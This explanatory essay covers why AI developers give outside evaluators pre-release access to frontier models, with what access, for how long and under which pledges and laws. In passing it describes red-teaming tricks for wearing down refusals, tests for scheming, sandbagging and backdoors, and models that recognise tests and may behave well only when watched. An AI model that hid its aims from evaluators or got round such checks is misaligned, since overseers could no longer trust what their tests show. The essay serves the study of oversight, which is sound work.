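# Why AI developers ask outsiders to criticise their models before release

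## Who reviews a model before it is released

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do when it is released. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train and release these models, and they are called developers or labs. Before a launch, a developer usually gives an early version of the model to people outside the company and asks them what is wrong with it. Some of these reviewers look for dangers, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others measure how capable the model is, or use it for their own work and report back.

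In the United States and the United Kingdom, outside review before release depends largely on voluntary agreements, so the developer has a good deal of say over who gets the model and which version they get.

### From training to launch

A developer first trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text and other data over weeks or months, saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse requests that the developer considers harmful. The developer also adds safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that scan a conversation and block it when it turns to a forbidden subject.

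A developer can release the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is more permissive, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. A test result therefore means little unless the tester states which checkpoint they tested and which safeguards were on.

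The developer's own staff do most of the testing, typically in the two stages described in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They first test what the model can do and whether it crosses a threshold the company set in advance for some severe harm. Anthropic, for instance, judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer applies safeguards and then tests whether they work. Outside reviewers can take part in either stage.

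The best time to bring in outsiders depends on what they are reviewing. The Frontier Model Forum advises that a review of the developer's test designs is most useful early on, while the developer can still improve them. Hands-on testing is most useful late, on a version that resembles what users will get. In practice, outsiders often work on an early checkpoint while the developer is still preparing the release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and based them on an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic launched the model 47 days later, on 9 November, so METR's observations don't cover any changes Anthropic made in between.

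On launch day the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests on the model and often summarises what outsiders found. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers many topics, including the risk of catastrophic misuse, hacking ability and the handling of sensitive requests. Its opening summary has one sentence on METR, reporting that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of how far the model could speed up AI research.

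Until then, most reviewers have to keep quiet. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a reviewer from revealing confidential information. An embargo is narrower, because the reviewer agrees only to wait until a set time, usually the launch, before publishing.

### Five kinds of reviewer

The reviewers who get the most attention in debates about AI safety are safety evaluators, outside organisations that specialise in testing models for dangerous capabilities or misbehaviour. Two examples are Apollo Research and METR. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. METR assessed how much AI research and development Mythos 5.2 could do by itself, and concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked.

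An outside review may involve little new testing. When METR (2026) assessed the previous model, Mythos 5.1, it reached its own judgement but relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic, the model's developer. That material included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran only a few experiments of its own, as supporting evidence.

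Government institutes do similar work, focusing on national security. The main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their staff want to know what a model could do for a hostile state or a criminal, so they often test it with its protections off. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network whose builders had not deliberately included a way to break in. The models' cyber safeguards were disabled, and the researchers warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform for the public. AISI has written that the science is too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe, but that an evaluation can give a snapshot of what the system can do and where it is vulnerable.

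Benchmark organisations score models on fixed tests and publish comparisons. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs models from many developers through the same set of tests and ranks them, and ARC Prize sets puzzles that are easy for most people and have been hard for AI. Developers use these organisations mainly to get scores that outsiders will accept as comparable with their rivals' scores, rather than to assess danger. OpenAI distinguishes claims that compare models under equivalent conditions from claims about what a model can do at its best or how well its safeguards hold, and sets separate standards of evidence for them.

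Business customers try a new model on the work they would use it for. A firm that sells a coding assistant will want to know whether the model can finish a long job in a large codebase, how often it makes mistakes and what it costs to run. Developers use some early users' feedback in their publicity. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports testers' view that the new models communicate more clearly than the old ones.

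The remaining reviewers are writers and video makers, who use a model before launch and may describe it in public once the embargo ends. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. Developers ask these people for their impressions, and the public gets a review on the first day. Plenty of influential commentary also comes from people who use only public material. Mowshowitz (2026), for example, discussed a system card at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, two days after launch.

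### How OpenAI divides the work

Developers classify outside safety work in their own ways. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. These differ mainly in who chooses the method.

In an independent evaluation, OpenAI gives an outside team access to an early checkpoint, and the team runs its own tests to assess a particular capability. For GPT-5, outside teams evaluated how long the model could work by itself, whether it would deceive its overseers, how well it could plan laboratory work, and how good it was at hacking.

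In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outsiders check the reasoning. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download and alter. Because someone with bad intentions might retrain the model to be dangerous, OpenAI tried to do so itself to see how bad the worst case was. Few organisations outside the big labs have the infrastructure to repeat the exercise, so over several weeks OpenAI showed its methods and results to outside assessors and collected their recommendations. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but reviewers who only read about an experiment can miss errors that would show up if they ran it, a limit the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

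In expert probing, developers choose reviewers for their knowledge of a subject, such as biology, rather than for their skill in testing AI. OpenAI asked a panel of biology experts to work through scenarios they had devised with GPT-5 and with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. The experts used a helpful-only model, a version that answers every request, however harmful. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and noted where it gave step-by-step help and where it only summarised.

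OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. A red teamer might word a request to get around the model's training, press the model over a long conversation until it stops refusing, or write a chemical's name in an unusual notation. The experts on the biology panel judged how useful the answers were, and had no refusals to get past. OpenAI lists its red teaming and its work with CAISI and AISI separately from the three categories, so the categories cover only part of what outsiders do before a launch.

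### How outside review developed

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to probe GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, also tested GPT-4 before its release and did the same for Anthropic's Claude 2 a few months later. Many people in AI safety understandably assumed that outside testing before release was now routine.

As of 2024, METR seemed to have had no special access to any new model since the first half of 2023. Google DeepMind had given AISI limited access to a model before release, the only recent case on the public record of a developer doing so with an organisation that tests for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had also let a small set of outside groups test a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks. Red teaming was more common but less intensive. An expert might spend about ten hours trying to draw bad behaviour out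 of a model, whereas a safety evaluator would bring tests that had taken thousands of hours to build. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico at the time that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

Agreements with governments made access more regular. The UK had set up its institute in 2023. The American centre announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed.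 The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which a private evaluator could not easily offer.

Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it in September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* said that American systems should be secure before partners see the models. AISI could do little about this because testing in Britain is voluntary.

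The American centre is in a weak position to go first. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

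Meanwhile the administration has been pressing companies to hire reviewers of their own. On 29 September six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to bring evaluators inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access close to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

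In early December the White House set deadlines for the accord. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are still voluntary, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

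## Why developers ask for criticism before release

OpenAI was recruiting outside critics in 2022, four years before the White House Accord, so political pressure can't be the only reason developers ask for criticism. Developers give several other reasons, mostly about safety and trust. They also have commercial reasons, which they state less often but are fairly easy to infer from how they sell their models.

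### Fixing defects before launch

Developers would rather hear about defects while they can still fix them. According to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), a marketing article about Claude Opus 4.6, a few customers got the model days before everyone else, and their assessments directly shaped the version that Anthropic released. Paulo Arruda, an engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify, told Anthropic that when testers find problems, Anthropic "listens and iterates". The article doesn't name any defect that Anthropic fixed as a result, so it is better evidence of the stated motive than of actual fixes.

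It's safe to infer that defects are easier to fix before launch, though Anthropic doesn't claim this. After launch, users have already run into the defect, and some customers have built software that relies on the model's behaviour and might break if it's fixed. If the developer has released the model's weights, it can't recall the copies.

A small calculation shows when a review is worth its cost to the developer. The numbers are invented, and the costs are in arbitrary units. Let *p* be the chance that the developer's own tests have missed a serious defect, and *q* the chance that outside reviewers find it if it is there. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.5, the review costs 2, and dealing with the defect costs 5 before launch or 50 after.

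Without a review, the developer expects to lose 0.2 × 50 = 10. With one, it pays 2 for the review, and if there is a defect it has an even chance of paying 5 or 50, so its expected cost is 2 + 0.2 × 27.5 = 7.5. The net gain is therefore 2.5, which can also be written as:

*p* × *q* × (50 − 5) − 2 = 0.2 × 0.5 × 45 − 2 = 2.5

With the other numbers fixed, the review is worthwhile only if *q* is above 2 ÷ (0.2 × 45), or about 0.22. A rushed review with a one in ten chance of finding the defect would lose the developer 1.1 on average. The chance of a missed defect, *p*, matters just as much. If *q* stays at 0.5, the review stops being worthwhile once *p* falls below about 0.09. A developer with excellent internal tests therefore has less to gain from outsiders, but one that wrongly believes its tests are excellent will reach the same conclusion.

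The formula assumes that the developer fixes every defect the reviewers find. If it fixes only half of them, perhaps because it won't delay the launch, the gain falls to 0.25.

It also assumes that the developer bears the full cost of a defect. Suppose that 30 of the 50 falls on other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the model helped carry out. Finding the defect early then saves the developer only 15, so the developer loses 0.5 on the review, although society as a whole still gains 2.5. This is a standard argument for making companies legally liable for the harm they cause. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a version of it from Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who called for "robust legal liability" and said that the American people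 bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions.

### Skills and workloads that the developer lacks

Some defects are hard to see without specialist knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, gives this as a reason for bringing in outsiders. A biosecurity specialist may notice that an innocent-looking answer about biology could help someone cause harm, and an experienced hacker can judge whether a skill the model showed in a test would work in a real attack. Keeping a permanent team for every such subject would be expensive. In classified areas, the developer may not have the necessary data.

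Outsiders can also find faults in the developer's tests. A common test of hacking ability is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A good score might show that the model could carry out real attacks, or only that it is good at puzzles, and the Forum suggests that reviewers check which. Reviewers who rerun a test can find that slightly rewording a question changes the score.

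Business customers can also test a model on their own work, which is hard to reproduce inside an AI company. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, had experienced lawyers try Opus 4.6 on legal tasks and ran it through its own benchmark, where it scored 90.2%. At bolt.new, which helps people build software by describing it, testers avoided sharing their early impressions to keep from biasing one another. One of them gave the model a chart bug that its predecessor had failed to fix at least five times. Opus 4.6 traced the bug to eight searches running at once and other requests bypassing a rate limit. At Shopify, an engineer had the model translate a large code library from one programming language to another.

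These are all successes, as expected in a marketing article. The most useful evidence about criticism comes from Ben Lafferty, the Shopify engineer who tried the translation. He said this was one of the first early-access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give, which implies that he usually had some.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiring the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic pointed to Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI and said that evaluators working inside a developer could identify blind spots.

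### Evidence for the decision to release

A developer has to decide whether its model is safe enough to release. OpenAI says that outside assessments give it additional evidence for such decisions and protect it against "self-confirmation". That worry is reasonable, because a team that has spent months on a model and wants to release it may interpret an ambiguous test result too favourably, and so may the colleagues who designed the test.

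A second opinion matters most when a result is close to a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model whose ability to do AI research by itself falls just below the level that would count as dangerous. A small error in the test could change what the developer has to do next, so it's worth having someone else repeat the test. If several groups reach the same answer by different methods, the developer can be more confident still. This works only to the extent that the groups are independent, because a reviewer who relies mainly on the developer's own data tends to repeat the developer's mistakes.

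A reviewer can also agree with a developer's conclusion while doubting part of the reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. The review came out in November, so the public learned of the disagreement almost four months after 15 July.

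It is hard to tell how much outside evidence influences developers when it conflicts with their launch plans. OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but its examples are changes to testing methods and results that it added to its overall assessment. It doesn't describe cancelling a launch because of an outsider's findings.

### Making safety claims believable

A developer might want outside reviewers even if they found nothing new, because the public has little reason to take the developer's word. OpenAI says it hopes to build trust by inviting outsiders. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety. Some of that information would help criminals, and some, such as details of its training methods, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions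 and as much of the evidence as they can.

The same argument appears at length in work by people outside the big developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare AI with corporate finance, where auditors see confidential accounts and publish an opinion that investors can use. They think the public is right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. Several of the co-authors work at METR or Apollo Research, which could get more work if developers took the advice. The comparison with finance holds only if the auditor is free to give an unfavourable opinion.

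That freedom matters because readers learn nothing from a reviewer who endorses everything. Suppose readers think a developer's safety claim has an 80% chance of being sound, and a reviewer then endorses it. If that reviewer endorses 90% of sound claims and 30% of unsound ones, readers should raise their estimate to 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%. If the reviewer endorses every claim, their estimate should stay at 80%. A developer that wants people to believe it therefore has some reason to invite a reviewer with a record of refusing to endorse some claims.

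METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This earlier criticism makes METR's later agreement about the July models more informative.

Personal ties between evaluators and developers can weaken the effect. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too close to the top developers. A lead outside investigator of a security incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The field is small, so ties like these are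 hard to avoid.

Credibility can also be worth money. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* draws a comparison with Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because of the ratings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a similar hope that AI companies will compete on safety. For now, AI buyers have no equivalent of a five-star rating, and the lack of technical standards makes outside assessments hard to compare.

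### Laws and pledges

No rule in Europe or the United States requires outsiders to test every frontier model before release. The closest is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act is binding and requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but the developers may use their own staff.

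Signatories of the Code's safety chapter accept a stricter duty. Besides doing their own evaluations, they must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for systemic risks, which include loss of human control and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the signatory searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

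The second exception could matter in practice. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies most fully to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that includes a description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so, although the disclosure might be embarrassing.

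The White House Accord of September 2026 is a four-part pledge, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The outsider therefore judges the company's controls and need not test each model before launch.

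The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of what it contains. Of the deadlines that followed in December, the one for the board committee is especially soft because companies will "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027, as Stan reported.

Still, a pledge can affect what a company does. Anthropic cited the Accord when it announced METR's closer access. Companies may also have a defensive motive, since a company that already has outside reviewers can more easily argue that it doesn't need a regulator. The Accord leaves room for later legislation, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as making self-regulation the US government's response to a series of safety failures. The motive probably varies between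 companies. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for regulation and called the Accord only "a start".

### Customers who are ready on launch day

Early access also helps sell the model. Anthropic says its early customers want to know whether a model is ready to ship to their own users the moment it launches. If it is, Anthropic earns revenue from their use from the first day, and the customers can offer something new before their competitors do.

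The customers also supply quotations. In Anthropic's article on Opus 4.6, a co-founder of Lovable, another company that helps people build software, praised the model's design quality, and bolt.new's head of marketing praised its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't say it gives early access to collect praise, so that motive is an inference, but the article shows the benefit. The customer gets some publicity too, which gives it a reason to praise the model in public, whatever it tells Anthropic in private.

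### What review costs the developer

Anyone with early access could leak the release date, a new feature or an embarrassing conversation with an unfinished model. Deeper access puts more at risk, because reviewers may learn how the developer trains its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows Anthropic's caution about this. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

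Review also takes staff time. Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from its own side. It didn't explain why, though giving someone access to a model over the internet shouldn't be hard. Repeating a large set of tests is harder because it takes a lot of computing power and may require equipment that the developer can't safely share. Evaluators who work inside the company will cost even more. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation.

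Delay may be the largest cost of a review, because a rival can launch in the meantime. In the calculation above, the review cost 2 and had an expected benefit of 4.5. If waiting for the reviewers also cost the developer 3 in lost sales, the total cost would be 5, which is more than the expected benefit. Developers therefore have a reason to keep reviews short and run them alongside other launch preparations.

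Finally, reviewers may find something embarrassing. They may publish it, and if the developer ignores a written warning and the defect later causes harm, the developer will look bad. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems. Ignoring a warning from an outside reviewer would be at least as hard to explain.

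### Is it mostly publicity?

There is some support for the view that developers mainly want good press, even if all of this is true. Curi reported that parts of today's evaluation system grew out of efforts to market new models, particularly through scores on coding and mathematics tests. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi of a "performance-only view of the world" that neglects issues such as how often models write insecure code. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has an interest in making this complaint.

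A developer may share a model before launch to get publicity or to find problems it can fix. Early access alone doesn't show which motive a developer has, but other evidence can.

| What to look at | Expected if the aim is repair | Expected if the aim is publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of access | Early enough to change the model | Just early enough for launch-day coverage |
| Choice of reviewers | People who are good at finding faults | People with a large audience or a respected name |
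| Unpublished reviews | Common | Rare, because nobody hears about them |
| Response to findings | The developer makes changes and tests again | The developer quotes the favourable ones |
| After a harsh review | The reviewer is welcome back | The developer looks for someone friendlier |

By these tests, publicity explains the safety work rather poorly. The US government's testing centre has completed dozens of evaluations, and developers get little press coverage from the ones that stay private, though they may gain goodwill in Washington. OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted for its open-weight model gpt-oss and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Anthropic gave METR more access in October 2026, after METR publicly found Anthropic's February report inadequate.

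This last case is weaker evidence than it seems that developers ask for criticism in order to fix their models. A developer that wants people to believe its safety claims would also keep a harsh reviewer, because that reviewer's approval is more convincing. It might keep the reviewer without changing anything in the model.

The customer programme looks more like publicity. Customers got Opus 4.6 only days before launch, and Anthropic published their praise in detail but left out their complaints. Lafferty's remark suggests that complaints do reach the company, so the programme probably serves both to publicise the model and to gather criticism.

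A better test would compare how often developers fix defects that reviewers are free to publish with how often they fix equally serious defects that reviewers must keep secret. A developer that cares about improving its model should fix both at about the same rate, whereas one that cares mainly about its image should concentrate on the defects the public will hear about. The test would require a dated list of what reviewers reported and what the developer changed, including the confidential findings, which outsiders don't normally see.

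## What reviewers are given and how long they have

A developer that wants outsiders to find defects has to give them the means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides these into access to the model, information about it, and time. The usefulness of each depends on the others. A reviewer with only a few days can't make much use of a long file on the training data. A reviewer who could only exchange messages with the model would be unlikely to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, even with a complete file.

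### From the public interface to the model's internals

Reviewers with the least access get the same product as everyone else on launch day, so the public is already exposed to any danger they find. The product's safeguards hide some of what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may prevent reviewers from running enough tests to draw a statistical conclusion.

The simplest form of pre-release access is black-box access, in which the reviewer sends text to the model and sees only its reply. If the model refuses a task, the reviewer can't easily tell whether it is unable to do the task or only declining to. Also testing a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse, removes most of the doubt. When Anthropic compared successive checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, it found three tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons on which later checkpoints did worse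 than earlier ones and refused more often. The helpful-only version didn't refuse and scored highly. An outsider with access only to the later checkpoints could have underestimated the model's abilities.

Reviewers can learn more if they can also switch off the developer's classifiers. OpenAI let organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety test GPT-5 with and without its safeguards, so they could separate the model's abilities from the safeguards' effect.

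Reviewers also benefit from seeing the model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer who can read these steps may catch sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to the chain of thought for this purpose. The method fails if the model doesn't write down what is influencing its behaviour.

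Even with good black-box access, nobody can try every possible input. Grey-box access gives the reviewer a partial view of the model's workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of opening its answer to a dangerous question with real instructions instead of a refusal. A reviewer who sees only the answers would probably need thousands of attempts to notice. With log-probabilities, the reviewer can calculate the chance of a particular opening before it ever occurs.

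Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, in which the reviewer trains the model further on their own examples. This can bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't. It is especially useful when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model, since some may do so to remove its refusals.

With white-box access, a reviewer can examine and alter the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. When Anthropic's own researchers suppressed internal patterns in Opus 4.6 associated with recognising a test, the model became modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse. A reviewer limited to text couldn't have run that experiment. According to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried white-box testing on a model whose weights were secret.

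### What the developer tells reviewers

It helps reviewers to know about the training data, the conditions in which people will use the model, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. Some of this information is easy to share, such as the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. A reviewer who has read the system prompt can check whether it is causing the model to refuse a request.

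Developers can share their test results in more or less detail. At one extreme, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Giving such an assurance takes little effort, but the evaluator has to take it on trust. At the other extreme, a developer can hand over full reports and transcripts, which would let reviewers look for mistakes in the developer's tests.

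METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why information about training data matters to reviewers. In one of METR's few experiments, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier models. But in its findings in Anthropic's system card, METR said it was plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for tasks of this kind. If so, the score is weaker evidence of the model's general ability to do AI research. A detailed account of the training might have settled the question.

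### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three Access Levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions and visible reasoning | An outline of training and test results, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
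| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Detailed test methods and the settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, with direct access to classifiers | Detailed training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or launches that depend on the result |

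They match the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term exactly. On their reading, AL1 is current best practice, AL2 is the state of the art, and AL3 goes beyond it. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways and that developers may give more access in private than the public record shows.

The levels distinguish kinds of access more clearly than amounts of time. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum time, although Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving too little time to design new tests. They also call AL1 best practice, but report that evaluators often get much less than 20 business days. A developer could therefore provide all the access listed under AL1 without giving evaluators enough time to use it.

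### Days of access and days of work

More time lets a reviewer run more tests, which matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work in one run out of 1,000, and a reviewer can complete 100 runs a day. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the sabotage at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − 0.999^*n*

Suppose a model has a fault that appears on average once in 1,000 runs, and a reviewer can do 100 runs a day. The reviewer has about a 26% chance of seeing the fault at least once in three days, and about an 86% chance in 20 days. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

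Reviewers also need time to prepare. Charnock and colleagues write that reviewers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They can run public benchmarks and try familiar tricks, so they mostly find obvious problems.

Two standards suggest giving reviewers at least 20 business days, though both allow exceptions. An appendix to the EU Code says this is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. (This period is separate from the 20-day public call for evaluators described above.) AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, says it is "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

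Disclosed windows are usually shorter. The blogger miclchen collected many of them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, with spot checks and corrections. In the table, the figures for Mythos 5.1 and for AISI's and Apollo Research's work on Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system cards. The rest come from miclchen's collection. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

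| Model and launch | Reviewer | Access | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Began 28 days before launch | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Began 7 days before launch | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Not stated | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Not stated | 8 days |
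| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | At least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Not stated | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Began 12 days before launch | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Not stated |

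A developer could meet a 20-day standard for access while giving reviewers far fewer days of testing. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. If it kept its access until the day before launch, it had 20 business days of access, but its three weeks of work come to about 15. Reviewers can also lose days when a test breaks or when a new checkpoint arrives and they have to start again.

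Even the number of working days is a rough measure, because two people do less in a week than ten people do. No other review in the table clearly reached 20 business days, and METR's access to Mythos 5.1 lasted half that long. The reviews in the table may not be typical, because many developers and reviewers don't disclose how long a review lasted. Evaluators who work inside a developer can have much longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI.

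### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday. Anthropic launched the model on Thursday 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most eight business days before the launch, and it has indicated that its testing window was shorter, according to miclchen.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. This is a serious problem when testing for scheming. In such tests, an evaluator puts a model in an invented situation where it could gain something by deceiving people, and watches what it does. A scheming model that recognised the test would have a reason to behave well until it was over, so good behaviour in a test the model may have recognised is very weak evidence of how it would behave when the stakes were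 real.

Apollo believed it would need substantial further experiments to learn much, and expected them to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. In their joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic wrote that Apollo's testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo's decision was sensible, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the summary, since it could have reported in the system card only that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment.

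AISI tested the same model, Opus 4.6, for three working days and reported finding no instances of it sabotaging AI safety research. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but it was better at recognising tests when researchers asked it to. It picked out the test from two conversations 80% of the time, against 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. When shown a single conversation, it recognised a test 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

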